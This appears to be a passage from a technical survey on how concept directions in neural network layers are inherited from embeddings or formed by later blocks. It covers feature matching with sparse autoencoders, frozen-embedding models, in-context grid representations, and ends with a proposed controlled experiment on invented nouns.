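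In GPT-2 small, feature turnover increases with depth by one criterion and is highest at the first step by the other. The thresholds explain part of the difference. The correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict, while under the cosine threshold of 0.3 a feature counts as preserved even if it has turned by 72 degrees. Correlation also compares activations, while cosine compares directions, and a feature can be active on the same words in two layers but have a different direction in each. Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for panic through six layers, with a correlation of at least 0.96 at each step.

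The large change at the first step is some evidence against the claim that layers maintain directions from the embeddings. However, features for single words persisted more than others, which fits the expectation that concepts expressed by one word are the most likely to be inherited.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, also asked where each feature came from. They compared its direction with those of features in the previous residual stream and in the current layer's attention and feed-forward outputs. A feature with a match only in the previous residual stream has probably carried over. One that also has a match in the current layer's outputs has probably changed, and one with a match only in those outputs is probably new.

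In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of features were most uncertain up to layer 5. After layer 18, fewer new features appeared and most carried over from earlier layers. Laptev and colleagues tested the matches between features by removing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one switched off. For features matched to the previous residual stream, removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so the matches partly reflect the network's computation.

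Many features fail to match even within a single layer. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders of the same size for the same model that allowed different numbers of features to be active at once. Only 50–76% of the features matched at a cosine of 0.7. Any count of the features that change between layers therefore needs a baseline from two autoencoders for one layer. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) found that the choice of sparsity also matters when matching features between layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

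Laptev and colleagues join matches between successive layers into a chain, because direct matches between distant layers are difficult to find. As with cosines between adjacent layers, every match in the chain can be good even when the last feature has little in common with the first.

An autoencoder can also produce a new feature for a concept that was linearly decodable one layer earlier, so a new feature does not necessarily mean that the layer created the concept. Balcells and colleagues describe a layer 2 feature for Estonia that is active almost only when two layer 1 features are both active, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. If a concept is present exactly when two linear features are both active, a linear probe on the earlier layer can detect it by adding their activations and applying a high threshold.

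### A lasting signal in a changing direction

The residual stream can preserve a signal while the concept direction turns by almost 90 degrees. In the calculation with independent turns, suppose each block keeps the existing difference between the classes and adds a vector 61% as long at right angles to it. The cosine between the directions before and after each block is then 0.853. After 27 blocks, the difference is 73 times as long as at the start and has a cosine of only 0.014 with the original direction, but it still contains the original shift at full length.

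Henry's average cosine of 0.285 could arise in the same way, if the network kept the initial shift and added another about 3.4 times as long at right angles to it. It could just as well arise if the network removed the old shift and added a new one. Probe transfer helps distinguish these cases. In the study of preferences, probes failed to transfer, so the old axis no longer gave a good reading, either because the signal was gone or because other content interfered.

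One can measure how much of a late direction comes from an early one by carrying the early differences forward at every token position, including what attention moves between positions, and subtracting the result from the late difference. If the carried part accounts for nearly all of the late difference and the early direction was consistent across contexts, the network has kept or re-encoded the concept, even if the direction has rotated a lot. If the remainder is large, the network may have created the direction.

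## Changing the task, the embeddings or the context

Probes and traced directions describe a network after training, when its embedding table and its blocks have already adapted to each other. Suppose the gender direction in a language model's embedding table has a cosine of 0.9 with the gender direction in layer 20. The table may have supplied the direction, and the blocks may have learned to preserve it. Or predicting pronouns in the later blocks may have required a gender signal, which training wrote into the table because that was easiest. The finished model looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as retraining the network with different labels or a different table, or changing the context while keeping the weights fixed.

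### The geometry of inputs and labels

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, separately varied the input arrangement, the labels and the activation function. In their simplest task, a network with one hidden layer receives points from four clusters and must output 0 for two clusters and 1 for the other two. A parameter $\delta$ sets the clusters' positions. At $\delta = 1$ they are all equally far apart, and a linear classifier can separate the classes. At $\delta = 0$ they form a square with each class on opposite corners, which is the exclusive-or problem.

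To compare the hidden layer with the inputs and the labels, Alleman and colleagues use kernel alignment. A kernel $K$ is a table of the dot products between every two inputs in a given representation, after subtracting the mean, and the alignment of two kernels is

$$C(K_1, K_2) = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1K_1)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_2K_2)}}$$

With labels of +1 and −1, the alignment between the cluster centres and the labels is 0 for exclusive-or and 0.58 for four equidistant clusters. If the hidden layer moves each class to a single point, its alignment with the labels is 1.

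The activation function had a large effect. Alleman and colleagues compared ReLU with tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. With equidistant clusters, both learned to separate the classes. But the hidden layer of the tanh networks came to resemble the labels, and other groupings of the four clusters became harder to decode from it. The ReLU networks kept more of the inputs' arrangement, and the other groupings became easier to decode. As $\delta$ increased, the tanh networks largely discarded the input geometry once $\delta$ passed a small threshold, whereas the ReLU networks changed gradually.

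ReLU and tanh networks differ because the two functions have different slopes. A ReLU unit has zero slope for inputs that do not activate it, so it learns only from inputs that already do, and a unit that happens to respond to one cluster specialises in that cluster. A tanh unit has almost no slope for inputs it already responds strongly to, so it learns mainly from the others and ends up responding similarly to the whole class. When Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping ReLU at 1, which makes it flat on both sides, the networks behaved almost exactly like the tanh networks.

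How much of the input's geometry a network preserves therefore depends partly on its architecture, even when the data and labels are the same. GELU, a common activation function in transformers, is flat on only one side, so we might expect it to preserve input geometry as ReLU does. The experiments did not include transformers.

On exclusive-or, neither kind of network produced a consistent label direction in its one hidden layer. The first of the earlier toy layers for exclusive-or has the same limitation, because a probe makes no mistakes on it but its abstraction is 0. More layers can help. On a task with 32 clusters and five labels that were not linear in the input, networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers became more aligned with the labels and less aligned with the input from layer to layer. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in image classifiers, including a ResNet-18, although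 its size varied.

These are small networks with explicit labels. A language model has no label for honesty, so the same pressure would act on its representation of honesty only to the extent that representing honesty helps to predict the next token.

### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute two features of a list of 32 bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd, which extends exclusive-or to four inputs. Each feature determined one output, so they were equally important to the task, but only the easy one was linear in the input.

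If all the bits vary equally and independently, the easy feature accounts for 1/32 of the input's variance, or about 3%. The hard feature accounts for none, because each bit is 1 equally often whether the sum is odd or even. A linear decoder also recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network.

After training, the network output both features with perfect accuracy on new inputs, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variance in the second-to-last layer. The two largest principal components (the directions of highest variance) split the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature and barely reflected the hard one. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving. When the hard feature was trained first, the gap narrowed but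 did not close, so the order of learning explains only part of the difference.

A search for concepts among the leading singular vectors of this network's activations would find the amplified feature and miss the created one, although the network depends on both equally. Across many concepts, spectral evidence of this kind would overstate how much networks rely on inherited directions. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found similar biases in image networks and transformers, but some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task shifted or reversed them.

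### Language models with frozen embeddings

A trainable embedding table isn't a necessary source of a concept direction if a language model can learn that direction without one. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) trained models of up to 0.5 billion parameters with embedding tables that stayed fixed throughout training. He drew each token as a small black-and-white image of its characters and converted the pixels into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The training loss of a 0.5-billion-parameter model with this table followed nearly the same curve as that of an otherwise identical model with a trainable table.

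However, images of words still contain some information about meaning. "Walked" and "talked" both end in "ed", so a direction for the past tense could be partly linear in the pixels. To remove this information, Bochkov also trained a smaller model with a fixed image of random noise for each token. Two differences between such vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.03 between them in 1,024 dimensions, so the abstraction of every concept is close to zero at the start. This model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

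Bochkov concludes that meaning emerges in the layers above the table. The loss curves make it likely that these layers represent many concepts, because predicting text requires representing them, but he did not probe the layers for concept directions. His other main evidence is a gap in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The model with frozen images scored 22.29%, and its trainable counterpart scored 11.37%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gap does not show that either model reasons better.

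A network with a frozen embedding table can also learn a substitute table in its first block. If the token vectors were linearly independent, a single matrix could map them to any new set of vectors, including one with a clean gender direction. Bochkov's smaller models have 65,536 tokens and only 1,024 coordinates, so their vectors can't be independent and a matrix alone cannot do this for the whole vocabulary, but nonlinear units can come closer. A gender direction after the first block would then be new relative to the frozen vectors, but the block would have produced it by looking up each token, without using context.

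Researchers can also freeze the embeddings after ordinary training to check how much a result depends on adapting them. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) did this for semantic roles, such as who did what to whom. Pretraining's contribution, measured as a gap in F1 score, was 12–19 points in the two larger models when the token embeddings could adapt to the new task. It fell to 3–4 points when all the embeddings except one separator token's were frozen. The remaining contribution was statistically significant in the two larger models but not in the two smaller ones. Pretraining had already shaped the frozen embeddings, so the experiment shows only what the blocks add to learned embeddings.

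### Structure that appears only in the prompt

A prompt can give familiar words relations they never had in the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk on the grid, a list in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. The prompt did not include the grid itself. The model's weights and embedding table stayed fixed, so they could not contain the arrangement.

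Park, Lee and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their two largest principal components. After about 1,400 tokens, the words in layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. The arrangement also depended on the layer. In another experiment, which used a ring that placed "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words were still close together in layer 6, in line with their usual meanings, but almost opposite each other in layer 26. The model's accuracy at naming a valid next word rose slowly and then quickly, and larger grids needed more context before the fast rise began.

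The new structure sometimes appeared alongside the old one. When Park, Lee and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the two largest components of layer 21, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth.

The grid may need very little computation, as Arditi argues in a blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). Some attention heads copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour, so each word's average activation becomes a mixture of its own vector and those of its neighbours:

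$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

Here $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. Arditi applied this step once to random vectors, and their principal components then showed a clear grid.

A ring of ten words shows why this works. Suppose the words start with vectors of equal length at right angles, so all cosines between them are 0. After one round of mixing, the cosine is 0.67 between neighbours, 0.17 between words two steps apart, and 0 between words further apart. Words near each other on the ring now have more similar vectors than words far apart.

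The mixture is a linear function of the current and previous tokens, so the prompt already contains the grid in linear form, even though no single word's embedding does. An input baseline for this experiment should therefore average each word's embedding with that of the word before it. If the grid appears in this baseline, the grid in layer 26 is not evidence of nonlinear computation.

Arditi also switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B to see which ones the task needs. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. In a random walk, the copied word is always a valid answer.

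| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Preserved |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without the induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost most of its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough to solve the task. Park, Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the grid matters. When they changed an activation's two largest components to match those of another word, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. The components may also contain other information about the word, such as which words came before it, so this result does not prove that the model uses the grid to make its predictions.

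As Arditi acknowledges, a single mixing step does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since the previous-token heads work from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers a theory of how both context length and network depth contribute. In its model, attention averages over earlier occurrences of related words. The error in this average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ at position $k$, so four times as much context halves it. Each further layer repeats the mixing. In the ring of ten words, five rounds would strengthen the slowest wave around the ring by a factor of five relative to the next slowest, making the ring much easier to see. The theory assumes the attention patterns instead of deriving them, and its main version leaves out residual connections. Yang, Tanaka and Hu report that their assumptions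 account for more than 70% of the attention connections in real models.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They mixed walks on a grid and on a ring, using the same 16 words, and found both shapes in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, in subspaces at right angles to each other. They expected copying to produce a single blend instead. But principal components are always at right angles, so the right angles would appear with a blend too. A fair comparison would apply Arditi's mixing step to the same walks. Their numerical measure does not clearly support the ring either. It should fall as neighbours move closer together, but it rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828.

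The steering experiment by Kowalyshyn and colleagues is more convincing. They took the average difference between activations in grid prompts and ring prompts, and added a multiple of it to the activation at the last token of new ring prompts. This shifted the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. "Grid rather than ring" therefore has a usable concept direction. The last word's embedding cannot supply this direction, because it depends on the earlier words of the prompt.

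Models also have trouble using this geometry. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models predicted valid next words when continuing the walk directly, but did much worse when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, even though the geometry was equally good in both cases. They also struggled with rules such as "move two steps down". The words' activations reflected the grid less well in examples of a rule than in the walk. Neighbour mixing would predict this, because the preceding token in an example is often not a neighbour on the grid.

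### Changing the conversation before a question

Context can also reverse a concept's reading along a fixed direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to identify factual answers to yes/no questions from Gemma 3 27B's activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They balanced the questions so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, which means the word's embedding alone doesn't indicate whether the answer is factual.

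They then placed a conversation before each question. After a scripted exchange in which a model claims to be conscious, the probe scored false answers to questions about the model's experiences as more factual than true ones, while its scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. The reversal appeared as soon as the model had a reliable factuality direction, about a third of the way through the layers, and persisted in later layers.

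The question, the answer and the probe were the same before and after the conversation, so the reversal must come from how the network combines the question and answer with the earlier text. The probe may partly detect which answer fits the role in the conversation, so the reversal does not show that the model came to believe the false answers. Lampinen, Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the probe on data that included prompts instructing the model to give opposite answers, but the probe still reversed in the later conversations.

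### A decisive experiment for one concept

None of these experiments changes the corpus and the embeddings together while tracking one concept through the layers. A new experiment could do this with the concept "edible" and 400 invented nouns, each with its own token. In corpus A, nouns 1–200 appear in sentences about food, such as "She cooked the blick", and nouns 201–400 in sentences about tools, such as "He repaired the dorp".

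A better control than assigning the nouns to these sentences at random is corpus B, which uses the same sentences but makes nouns 101–300 the edible ones. Random assignment would make the text harder to predict, by up to one bit wherever the noun had revealed whether the sentence was about food or tools, so the two models would differ in the difficulty of their task as well as in the concept. Text in B is as predictable as text in corpus A, and each noun can occur equally often in both, but the grouping from A has no connection with the surrounding words in B. Removing only the sentences in which two edible nouns occur together would not be enough, because word vectors can recover a direction from the other words that appear near those nouns.

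For a concept such as truth, the corpora would have to differ in which statements appear together. Lampinen, Li and colleagues cite synthetic experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues (2025), who argue that a truth direction can emerge because true statements tend to appear near one another.

One would train models on corpus A with three kinds of embedding table: an ordinary learned table, a table of frozen random vectors, and a frozen copy of the table from a model trained on corpus B. The copy contains no information about which invented nouns are edible in corpus A, but it does contain the usual relations between ordinary words, so it should avoid much of the slowdown that Bochkov saw with random vectors.

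The same probe would then be applied to every layer, starting with the embeddings, at the noun in neutral sentences such as "He saw the blick". It would be trained on 300 nouns and tested on the other 100. Testing on new nouns is essential because a linear probe with 1,024 coordinates can fit any labelling of 300 random vectors. With 100 test nouns, a score near chance has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the experiment would need several splits and training runs.

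| Corpus and table | Prediction if the learned table is necessary | Prediction if the blocks can form the direction |
|---|---|---|
| A, learned | High from the embeddings onwards | High in later layers; the embeddings may score high or low |
| A, frozen random | Chance at every layer | Chance at the embeddings, then a rise |
| A, frozen copy from B | Chance at every layer | Chance at the embeddings, then a rise |
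| B, any of these tables | Chance at every layer | Chance at every layer |

All the scores are for the grouping in corpus A. If corpus statistics produce the direction, it should appear only in models trained on corpus A, whichever part of the network stores it. A score above chance in the last row would point to a flaw in the experiment, such as nouns whose spelling hints at their group. When the embeddings score high, the first row's result is consistent with both accounts, and a researcher with only one ordinary trained model is in this position.

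A rise in the frozen models would not show whether the first block had only built a substitute embedding table. To test for a direction that depends on context, one could put one of four sentences before the neutral one: "The blick is edible", "The blick is inedible", "The blick isn't edible" or "The blick isn't inedible". The label is again an exclusive-or, here of "isn't" and "inedible", so a linear probe on the token counts stays at chance. If a single probe at the later "blick" works after all four sentences, the network has combined the words nonlinearly to create the direction.

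Freezing the embedding table changes where the concept can come from, but it also reduces the model's capacity to learn. A table with 65,536 tokens and 1,024 coordinates has 67 million parameters, about a third of a model with 0.2 billion. The frozen model may also need more training to reach the same loss, so one should compare the models both after the same number of steps and at the same loss. Models that use one table for input and output need separate tables here, because freezing a shared table would also restrict the predictions. The comparison should also cover several model sizes, since the contribution of the blocks to semantic roles grew with size.
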